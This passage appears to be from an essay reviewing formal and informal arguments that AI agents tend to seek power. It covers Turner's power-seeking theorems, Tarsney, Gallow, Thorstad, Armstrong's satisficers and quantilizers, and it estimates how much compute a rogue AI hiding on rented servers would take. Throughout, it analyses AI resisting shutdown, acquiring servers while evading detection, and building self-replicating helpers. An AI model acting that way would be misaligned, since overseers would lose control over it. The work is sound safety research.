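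Gallow objects that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a superintelligence will face only small downsides is assuming something about its desires. This is a good answer when the downside is a moral scruple. Thorstad, for example, wouldn't become more willing to rob a bank if he got better at it. The objection is less convincing when the downside is lost time or the risk of failure, since wasting a day or losing a server would set back almost any agent with a goal. Greater ability does reduce those downsides, but it can also improve the peaceful alternative, because a more capable agent may be able to finish its original task without the extra resources.

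It is also uncertain whether any AI will be in such a strong position. Carlsmith thinks this is "disturbingly plausible" if progress is very fast, but expects the first superintelligence to face many slightly weaker AI systems, some of them guarding it. Tarsney likewise finds that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

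An AI hiding on rented servers is nowhere near taking over the world, but taking one poorly protected server might be easy, almost certain to succeed and unlikely to attract attention. The defenders' reply could already apply to that one server, but it would stop applying once the next server became difficult or conspicuous to take.

### More, but how much more?

If the premises hold, an agent's demand for compute will tend to rise above the minimum it needs to run, but we can't infer from them by how much. Tarsney makes hardly any claims about how much more likely an agent is to choose more power over less, because such figures would require precise assumptions about how agents come by their goals. He adds that the lack of figures may not matter to people worried about catastrophe, since even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry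 about". It matters a great deal for predicting how much compute an AI would use.

Suppose the first server is worth $1,000 a month to an AI, and each further server is worth half as much as the one before. At a rent of $100 a month, the AI takes four servers, because the fourth is worth $125 to it and the fifth only $62.50. If the rent falls to $1, it takes ten, so a hundredfold drop in price multiplies its demand by only two and a half. Another AI, to which every server is worth $1,000 however many it already has, would keep renting more at either price. Both AIs have a use for more compute than they start with, so premise 1 is true of both, and we can't use it to tell which one we are dealing with.

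Falling prices can also remove the first AI's reason to stop renting servers. Bostrom expects the cost of resources to keep falling as an agent expands, and says that the agent might then go on acquiring them indefinitely, even if each addition were worth much less than the last. If each new server costs less than half as much as the one before, the next one is always worth renting, even when its value to the AI is less than a cent.

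## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued their case informally, and several researchers have since tried to prove parts of it by asking what we could expect an agent to do if we knew nothing about its goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) present what they call the first formal theory of the subject in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and most later theorems build on theirs. Together, these theorems establish a good deal about survival but much less about acquiring resources.

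### States, rewards and shutdown

The theorems are about an agent in a Markov decision process, which resembles a one-player board game with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function, which represents the agent's final goal, assigns every state a number, and the agent collects that number for each step it spends there. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate, γ, for each step it has to wait, so an agent with γ close to 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

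In the model, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. Shutdown can still carry a high reward, so the model allows for an agent that prefers to be shut down.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can't come back. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every other step.

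The power of a state s is the value an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

For each goal, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into an average per step.

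Suppose we draw the reward for each state uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 0.5, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. An inner state on the right has a power of about 0.67, because the agent can choose the better of two states. On the left, the state where the agent can settle has a power of about 0.58 if the agent is very patient.

### A vote among relabelled goals

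These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If every goal we considered rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold whichever goal we start with. They shuffle the goal's rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. When they say that "most" goals favour one action over another, they mean that, whatever the original goal, at least as many shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

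Suppose an agent values being in just one of the eight states and cares only about its average reward in the very long run. There are eight such goals, one for each state. With one of them, the agent values shutdown, so it shuts down. With four, it values an inner state of one of the rooms, so it stays on. With the other three, it values the start or an entrance, which it only passes through, so its choices make no difference to its long-run average.

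The proofs work by pairing goals. The right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does, plus one more way to settle. Whenever a goal makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms produces a goal that makes right better. At least as many goals therefore favor the right-hand room as favor the left.

### What they proved and what they conjectured

Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal, and tends to increase power, at every level of patience. This result applies only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, only the places where the agent could end up need to match. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown if there are enough other states in which they could stay.

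The theorems apply to the video game Pac-Man, for example. If a ghost will catch the player on the left, most reward functions favour going another way, because a living player can still reach thousands of different endings. This is true even though most of those reward functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

However, the same result applies to any single state in which an agent could remain. For most goals, the best long-run plan isn't to idle for ever in the exact centre of a room, or to hold exactly one server for ever, or exactly a thousand. Shutdown isn't the best plan for most goals because it is only one of many states in which the agent could end up. Most goals would favour a large footprint over a small one only if the large footprint led to more of these final states.

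Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. A natural argument for the conjecture is that an AI with a thousand servers can usually give up 999 of them, so it can reach every ending open to an AI with one server, and others too.

But the AI has to get the thousand servers first. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which seeking power is a detour. The agent chooses between a move that keeps three endings within reach and one that keeps only two of them. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the moves have powers of 0.75 and 0.67. Yet the less powerful move is best for two thirds of randomly drawn goals, because the agent's favourite ending is then one of the two, and the more powerful route only delays reaching it.

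Turner and colleagues also note that irregular randomness in the environment can break the match between sets of endings that their proofs rely on. A risk of discovery that rises with each new account is presumably an example of such randomness. They add that they don't yet understand formally when a power-seeking agent would disempower others.

The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally, which real AI systems rarely do. Turner later helped extend them to some less demanding agents, including ones that accept anything good enough. An appendix shows why the assumption matters, using an agent that must choose between two branches. The left branch leads easily to two endings. The right leads to three, but the agent can reach two of those only by finding two particular actions among an astronomical number. An agent that knows everything has a power of 0.75 on the right and 0.67 on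 the left. For one that hasn't found the two rare actions, the right is worth only 0.5, so it does better to go left. A rogue AI that could break into a data centre but couldn't get its software to run there would be in a similar position.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates some resources among the regions, saves the rest, and acts in each region, which may bring in new resources. It aims to maximise the sum of the values it places on the regions. Such an agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and will prefer to do so if it can gain more by using the resources elsewhere.

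Suppose a town's computers would add 10 to the agent's total if it used them for its own project. It takes them if it values the townspeople's use of them at 2, but leaves them alone if it values that use at 15. Thorstad objects that a result of this kind is about trade-offs between values, which people already discussed without the mathematics, and depends little on instrumental convergence. The objection seems fair. The model shows how an agent could take a town's computers without hostility, but only by assuming that the agent cares very little about the town.

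### Ten options or a hundred

Even where the theorems apply, we learn from them only which way an agent tends to lean. To see how hard it leans, suppose that an agent will be able to choose among k outcomes but hasn't yet found out what they are worth to it. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then the best of the k outcomes will on average be worth

k/(k + 1)

This is where the powers of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75 came from. The agent might take a risk to get more options, but it ends up with nothing if the attempt fails. The table gives the largest risk worth taking to have ten times as many options.

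| Options now | Average value of the best one | Largest risk worth taking for ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.9% |

With ten options, the agent can expect 0.909. With a hundred it could expect 0.990, so an 8% chance of losing everything would cancel the gain. (If failure meant shutdown, and shutdown was worth 0.5 on average instead of nothing, it would accept a risk of up to about 17%.)

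The vote does not reflect this decline. Suppose the agent must choose between a door with one outcome behind it and a door with ten different ones. Its favourite outcome is behind the second door 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. If the choice is between ten outcomes and a hundred, its favourite is among the hundred 100 times in 110, which is also 91%. But the average difference in value between the doors falls from 0.41 to 0.08.

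An AI with these values would take large risks to avoid shutdown, but only small risks to gain more options once it already had many.

### Ranking sets of lotteries

Tarsney's more general approach shows that the incentive needn't shrink for every kind of goal. He drops the board and the step-by-step rewards. His agent goes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it can value the outcomes in any way. Each position in the series gives the agent access to a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

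He then asks what a "random agent" would choose. This is an expected-utility maximiser whose goal we know nothing about, except that it isn't indifferent to everything. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and no pattern of preferences is impossible. The answer depends on what we mean by a wider range:

| Relation | When position X is more powerful than position Y | What a random agent does |
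|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends the lotteries at Y in every direction | Chooses X, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X, but may be no more likely |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose X |

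Extending the lotteries in every direction means that at X the agent could do anything it could do at Y, and could also shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would want to make one more likely and another less likely, so every such agent prefers X. It would even accept a small enough risk to get there.

Survival counts as power by inclusion. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so its only lottery is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it could presumably get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also counts as power, or at least never reduces it, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Compute can count as power in the stronger sense of interiority, if it makes the agent a little more successful at whatever it tries.

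But that holds only if acquiring the compute has no downside, and in the earlier example each new account brought a risk of discovery. A rogue AI that opens another account gains some abilities and loses others, such as the ability to remain unnoticed with the same probability as before. Its new set of lotteries no longer includes the old one, so neither position ranks above the other by inclusion. Tarsney concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, and that his two strictest relations will therefore rarely, if ever, apply exactly.

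### Easy to please and hard to please

One might hope for a better measure that could rank every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that there isn't one, if a higher rank has to mean that a random agent is more likely to choose the position. His proof uses a choice between two abilities, which is easy to follow with ten outcomes:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
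- The agent can favour one outcome, giving it a 25% chance and each of the others about 8%.

An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes and dreads the tenth should choose the ability to rule one out. It then gets what it wants for certain, whereas favouring a good outcome would leave an 8% chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one of the ten should choose the ability to favour an outcome, which gives it a 25% chance of success, compared with 11% if it ruled out one of the others. Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which ability a random agent would choose, so we can't rank the two abilities by power.

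The distinction also changes how much an agent would risk for more options. Suppose an agent is so hard to please that each outcome has only a one in a thousand chance of being useful to it. Its chance of having a useful outcome is about 1% with ten options and 9.5% with a hundred. It would therefore accept nearly a 90% risk of losing everything to go from ten options to a hundred, whereas the agent with evenly spread values would accept only 8%. If each outcome instead had a one in a thousand chance of being bad, an agent with ten options would be practically certain to have a good one already, so it would accept almost no risk to gain ninety more. To predict how much compute a rogue AI would try to get, knowing how easily it is satisfied is probably more useful than knowing that it benefits from more options.

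Tarsney does find that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is a position no expected-utility maximiser could improve on, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because an agent's expected utility changes only slightly when the lotteries open to it change slightly. But whether an agent would gamble for such power still depends on how likely it already is to get what it wants. An agent with a 1% chance of getting the only outcome it wants should stake everything on a takeover that has a 2% chance of success, while an agent with a 99% chance should refuse unless the takeover is more than 99% likely to work.

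One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anything the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power can limit another's. This is usually the case with computing power, since a rogue AI and a paying customer can't both have full use of the same chip at the same time.

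### Why Gallow gets even odds

Gallow also assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals, but his conclusion looks like the opposite of Turner and colleagues'. He draws the desires of Sia, his imaginary superintelligence, at random. He assumes that we expect her to like every possible world equally, that she is as likely to like a world more than expected by a given amount as less by the same amount, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. He then proves that in any one-off decision between two acts, such as staying on and shutting down, she is equally likely to prefer either.

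The proof assumes that Sia prefers the act with the higher expected utility, and that how much she likes each world is distributed symmetrically around the average. The difference between the two acts' expected utilities is therefore equally likely to favour either act.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about whether the agent controls what happens after its first choice. In Gallow's one-off decisions, each act leads to a fixed lottery, and Sia has no further say in the outcome. Suppose ten futures are possible if she stays on. If chance picks one, staying on is worth 0.5 on average, the same as shutdown, and she is equally likely to prefer either. If she can pick the future herself, staying on is worth 0.909 on average, and she prefers it 10 times in 11. Turner and colleagues, like Tarsney, assume the agent can pick.

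When Gallow considers a series of decisions, he too finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait to see tomorrow's. Unless today's prize is the one she would like best, she has reason to wait. A running AI normally has further decisions to make, so this version seems the better guide to whether it would resist being switched off.

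Gallow notes another difference, which is that Turner and colleagues leave Sia's choice out of their descriptions of possible worlds. He thinks it should be included, in case she cares about it. A Sia who does care might stay on, do nothing, and still like the result less than if she had shut down. Tarsney's argument that survival includes everything shutdown offers would then fail. The even odds don't depend on this detail, however, because Gallow's proof works with or without it.

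He also denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives the roulette, she gets the same choice again. Only the roulette leads to further choices, so the bias favours it. Staying alive usually keeps options open, but an AI could face a similar choice if its safest course was to leave a copy of itself on a disk and nobody would ever run that copy. Running on rented servers would risk discovery but allow it to go on making decisions.

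### Dreamland

Thorstad's objections concern what the theorems imply for real AI systems. In Thorstad's view, Turner and colleagues argue mainly that agents would avoid shutdown, but they need to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent might well resist shutdown so that it could go on saving whales, without seeking that much power.

He also suggests using the same theorem to steer agents toward harmless behaviour. Developers would replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options available elsewhere, so by the theorem most goals are best served by going there. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland.

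Defenders could accept this conclusion, but then the threat would be easy to fix. They could also reply that an intelligent agent would see through the trick, because a thousand ways of counting sheep are hardly better than one. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but points out that it undermines the original argument. If splitting shutdown into a thousand states wouldn't change what the agent did, then we can't infer much about whether it would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state. This is a strong objection to the counting, because we can't say how many options an agent has until we know which differences matter to it, and that requires knowing something about its goal.

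Thorstad's other main objection is that relabelled goals have no influence on anyone's behaviour. He says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create far more criminal relabellings without making him more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that we need to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

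Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when we know nothing else, but accept that we do know something else, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply only that goals that don't encourage the bad kind of power-seeking may still be hard to find. Tarsney is also careful to say he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself, but says that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to think such a dislike more likely than a liking for power, so agents might on balance still lean towards power. That reply assumes we know nothing about the agent, which Thorstad disputes.

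In the same paper, Thorstad objects that the theorems are about agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with a simple kind of reward learning that doesn't capture even human thought. This objection is weaker, because Turner and colleagues prove results about which actions are best for a given goal, and those actions are the same however the agent works them out.

Even if Thorstad's objections failed, the theorems would leave a gap on the question of compute, because they concern the number of states an agent can reach, which is a poor measure of the hardware it needs. A chess program on an old laptop can reach more positions than there are computers in the world. Dreamland could likewise contain an enormous number of states and still run on a single server.

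## Goals that can be satisfied

How much compute an agent acquires depends partly on what would satisfy it. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon observed that people seldom search for the best option and usually take one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that meets a set standard. Whether an AI of this kind would settle for a few servers depends on how high its standard is and how it chooses among the options that meet it.

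Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking, an idea he credits to Simon. At a cafeteria counter, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser continues to the end of the counter, or until time runs out, and then takes the best meal. A more subtle optimiser also stops early if it expects that further searching would not be worth the effort. It might stop at the same dish as the satisficer, but it needs more information because it has to estimate the chance of finding something better.

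Whether someone satisfices or optimises is separate from how much they want. Schmidtz points out that a satisficer can set an extravagant standard for what is satisfactory, such as being a millionaire by the age of thirty. An optimiser can be moderate if a modest bundle of goods would satisfy her as much as possible. An AI that would settle for ten thousand servers is a satisficer, but it would use far more servers than a maximiser that has a use for only two.

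According to Schmidtz, people satisfice because they have many goals. A philosopher he knew listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first house that had 85% of them. The first one he looked at scored 85%, so he bought it. He might have found a better one, but the search would have taken time from the rest of his life. Schmidtz doesn't think that being satisfactory is ever a reason to prefer a worse option to a better one, though. If you get simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000 for your house, and you would prefer the larger, you can't justify taking the smaller by saying that it is enough, because the larger is enough too.

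The house buyer stops looking because he has other things to do, but an AI with a single goal has nothing else to do. People's habit of settling for enough is therefore weak evidence that such an AI would settle.

### Three agents and one gamble

Writers on AI have used the word "satisficer" for agents that behave quite differently. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent that values paperclips and has a target of nine. If n is the number of paperclips, we can build that target into an agent in at least three ways:

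- A threshold satisficer accepts any option for which the expected number of paperclips, E[n], is at least 9. It has no preference among the options that pass.
- A capped maximiser takes the option with the highest E[min(n, 9)]. It counts every paperclip up to the ninth and gives no value to any beyond that.
- A searcher considers plans one at a time and takes the first for which E[n] is at least 9.

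The capped maximiser has a bounded utility, meaning that the value it assigns to outcomes has an upper limit. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a choice that distinguishes it from the others. The agent can have 20 paperclips for certain, or a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. The results below use a million as the astronomical number.

| Agent | 20 for certain | 90% chance of a million | Choice |
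|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | Worth 20 | Worth 900,000 | The gamble |
| Capped maximiser | Worth 9 | Worth 8.1 | The 20 paperclips |
| Threshold satisficer | Good enough | Good enough | Either |
| Searcher | Good enough | Good enough | Whichever it considers first |

Only the capped maximiser has a reason to avoid risk. The threshold satisficer would accept even a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, because the expected number is ten, although it would almost certainly get none.

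The threshold satisficer is better at stopping, however. Armstrong notes that once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips, it expects nine and is satisfied. The capped maximiser values the same position at only 8.1, so it may keep counting the paperclips obsessively to raise that value. It does this because of the same aversion to failure that makes it refuse the gamble.

Some bounded goals have a ceiling that the agent can never reach. Another reader suggests a value of n/(n + 1) for n paperclips, which is 0.9 for nine paperclips and 0.99 for ninety-nine. The value keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it, so the agent always has a reason to make another paperclip, though the thousandth adds only about a millionth.

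### Counting the paperclips again

Bostrom argues that a capped maximiser could acquire resources without limit even if its goal is very limited. His example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and to correct any mistakes. Each test is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring more resources for the tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's later book, gives a version with ten paperclips as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense.

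Bostrom's condition is that the agent would do this "if there were no relevant cost". To see how much this condition matters, suppose that having 32 good paperclips is worth 1 to the agent and anything else is worth 0. When it finishes, it estimates a 1% chance of a mistake. Each check finds and corrects 90% of the remaining mistakes, so the first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009, the third 0.00009, and so on.

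If checking has no downside, the agent never stops. But suppose each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining the result, perhaps because the activity attracts someone who takes the paperclips away. The agent then stops after two checks, because a third would add slightly more risk than it removed. If the risk is a hundred times lower, at one in a million, the agent still checks only four times.

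A second goal has a similar effect. If the agent also cares a little about saving electricity, and the electricity for each check matters to it as much as a 0.001 chance of success, it checks only once. The house buyer stopped looking for much the same reason. The agent in Bostrom's example has no other goal that competes with checking, and perhaps nothing to fear from anyone, so even a tiny gain makes another check worthwhile.

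Schmidtz discusses an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that it is always better to wait another day before drinking it. No day is best, but never drinking the wine is worse than drinking it on any day, so a sensible immortal picks a date. An AI that had to stop checking before it could get any value from its paperclips would have the same reason to pick a date to stop. Bostrom's agent doesn't have to stop, because it keeps the paperclips while it checks.

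A deadline can end the checking even if checking uses no resources. Bostrom notes that, on the standard account, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips on a desk at noon on Friday, a count on Friday afternoon can't change whether the agent succeeded. Extra compute is useless to the agent after noon, though it might still want a great deal before then.

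Endless checking also doesn't have to take much hardware. An agent with no deadline can repeat the same count on one server forever. It has a reason to get more hardware if recounting would keep missing the same mistake, such as one caused by a faulty camera, and finding it would take new instruments or a much more elaborate analysis. It may also want more hardware to finish quickly if somebody could interfere in the meantime.

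The argument therefore works best for an agent with one goal, no deadline and almost no risk in expanding. It soon fails for an AI in hiding. Once such an AI is 99.99% sure it has met its paperclip goal, taking even a one-in-a-thousand risk to become surer would leave it worse off.

### From satisficer to maximiser

The threshold satisficer avoids the problem of endless checking, but Armstrong argues that it has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A satisficer sometimes makes a decision with a lower expected utility than a maximiser would. So for any utility U, and for agents that are otherwise alike,

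E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists]

A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold could carry out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser that would carry it out. Becoming a maximiser may be simpler if the AI can rewrite its own code. Armstrong concludes that unless designers rule out every variant of this move, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

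He allows an exception if other agents penalise maximisers for being maximisers. This could be a big exception for a rogue AI. One of his readers points out that an attempt to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail, so a satisficer might prefer modest demands that others are more likely to accept.

The inequality also doesn't show that the satisficer would choose to become a maximiser. If the satisficer expects to make 9.5 paperclips by ordinary means, it passes its threshold of nine whether or not it changes, so it has no reason to prefer either option. When a reader raised this, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser is sure to meet the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. His argument is therefore most persuasive when the satisficer would otherwise fall short.

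Another reader supplied an example of exactly that. Sally, a threshold satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10 instead. Sally knows that she won't be able to refuse the 9, because they meet her target. As a satisficer she can therefore expect

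½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so if she turned herself into one she could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Becoming a maximiser meets her target and remaining a satisficer doesn't, so she rewrites herself before the show.

Sally needs to do this only because she judges each decision separately. If she could choose her whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepts this, but thinks it supports his argument, because a satisficer that chose whole strategies would behave like a maximiser in many situations without any rewriting.

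The example also depends on what kind of satisficer Sally is. If she were a capped maximiser, 9 and 10 paperclips would be worth the same to her, so she would expect 8.5 either way and have no reason to change. One critic of Armstrong's post proposes a goal that penalises excess. In simplified form, it is worth 1 if the agent ends up with 9 or 10 paperclips and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal has a strong reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because it would then make too many and score 0.

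Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. He is right about the terminology, but if the agent is a maximiser, Bostrom's argument applies to it again. An agent with this goal maximises its chance of having nine or ten paperclips, and it could use any amount of compute to make sure of the number, because the goal doesn't penalise surplus servers as it does surplus paperclips. To limit the agent's footprint, a designer would have to include compute in the goal, perhaps by subtracting a small amount of utility for every server the agent holds.

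A satisficer might also build a maximiser without becoming one itself. One of Armstrong's readers thinks this is the more serious problem, because a simple way to get enough of something is often to build a helper that gathers as much of it as possible. For example, an AI that needs $5,000 to rent servers for a year could write a program that earns money and copies itself to more machines. The AI would be satisfied once it had its $5,000, but the program would carry on unless the AI had included a way to stop it.

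The helper doesn't have to be a strict maximiser, since a machine that only copies itself could do a lot of damage. Armstrong thinks that programming an AI not to unleash "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky. An AI that did unleash one would be hard for outsiders to distinguish from an AI that wanted unlimited compute, even though its own goals were modest. A capped maximiser would have some reason to keep its helper small if a growing operation might attract investigators. A threshold satisficer would have that reason only if the risk took it below its threshold.

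### Many ways to be good enough

By 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. Suppose an AI needs only one paperclip and can make it by pressing a button. It could press the button and do nothing more, or it could rewrite itself, write an enormous novel or send out another AI to remake the universe, provided that something presses the button. All of these plans are good enough. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to do the minimum, though we tend to imagine that it would. Designers who want that behaviour have to add it deliberately.

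The rule an agent uses to choose among adequate plans can matter more than its goal. Suppose an AI could do a job well enough with any number of servers from 1 to 100. If it chooses among those numbers at random, it will take more than ten servers 90% of the time and about 50 on average. If it instead considers the smallest number first and stops at the first adequate plan, it will take one.

Attempts to fill the gaps in the definition can backfire. A threshold satisficer's expected utility may be at least nine today but drop below nine tomorrow, so designers might require the AI never to let that happen. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that an AI with this requirement could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold. It would then receive no more information, so its expectations could never fall.

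Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) helped to settle whether satisficers share the tendencies that the original power-seeking theorem established for maximisers. The paper defines a satisficer that chooses with equal probability among all the outcomes that reach its threshold. In its Pac-Man example, the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player immediately, the player survives and gets a cherry, or the player survives and gets an apple. The outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3.

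There are six ways to assign the values. In two of them, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both reach the threshold, so the satisficer has an even chance of surviving. On average over the six assignments, the satisficer survives two times in three. A maximiser survives equally often, because it chooses death only in the two cases where death is worth 10.

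Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general result for agents whose choices are "retargetable", meaning that swapping the values of outcomes can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. If a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller one, the goals that make the larger set more likely outnumber those that make it less likely by at least n to one. As in the original theorem, they count the goals by swapping values among the outcomes.

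The result comes from counting outcomes and reveals very little about how demanding the agent is. It holds equally for an agent that tries to get as little utility as possible and for one that ignores its goal and chooses an outcome at random. In the Pac-Man example, the random agent would survive two times in three, the same average as the satisficer, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. So the satisficer in the theorem tends to end up with power because most of the adequate outcomes involve it, not because the agent wants a great deal.

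Choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning a steering wheel. Reaching the destination will probably take a working car and plenty of fuel, while random steering will soon run the car off the road. Their satisficer is like the driver with a random destination, because it chooses an outcome without considering how hard it is to reach and then does whatever is necessary to reach it.

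This leaves out effort, which a satisficer would normally save. The cafeteria customer takes the first adequate meal because it is close at hand. A searcher that comes across easy plans first would likewise tend to choose them. The theorem doesn't cover such a searcher, because its choices depend on more than the expected utilities of the options. The theorem also doesn't determine how much compute a satisficer would take, because the answer depends on how we count outcomes, as in the Dreamland example. If we counted only two outcomes, "one server" and "more than one", in the example with 1 to 100 servers, the random satisficer would take a single server half the time.

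Turner and Tadepalli give a reason to expect the tendency to become stronger as AI improves. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning program called DQN couldn't find its way out of the first room, so it stayed there whatever its designers rewarded. A program that explores better will go to other rooms if the rewards are there, which makes it retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want to use one method for many tasks. They also list cases in which their results would not be worrying, such as an AI whose goals fit human interests or one whose decisions are not retargetable.

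### Limiting the effort instead of the goal

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that directly addresses how an agent chooses among adequate plans. Her "quantilizer" starts from a list of ordinary actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from a top share, such as 10%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The restraint comes from how the agent chooses, so the designer can make the goal as ambitious as they like.

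Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the guarantee in exact form. If D(a) is the probability that an ordinary person would take action a, and q is the share from which the agent chooses, then

probability that the quantilizer takes a ≤ D(a)/q

When q is 10%, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as a person to take any action, and it never takes an action that a person would never take. The expected harm from its actions is also at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. When q is 100%, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions people might take.

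Suppose an AI's job is to keep a website running, and one system administrator in a thousand would rent more than five servers for it. A 10% quantilizer would do so at most 1% of the time. If one administrator in a million would break into another company's computers, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000 tries. MIRI thinks this could also answer the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Handing the job to a maximiser may be a very effective way to reach a threshold, but people rarely do it, so a quantilizer rarely would either.

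The guarantee weakens if the agent makes many decisions. If each decision carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in after 100,000 decisions would be 63%. An AI that made a decision every minute would make that many in about ten weeks. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

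Carey shows that the best design also depends on what the designers left out of the goal. If the missing considerations can make an action worse than it looks, but only slightly better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If they could make some actions enormously better and others enormously worse, only plain imitation of people gives any guarantee.

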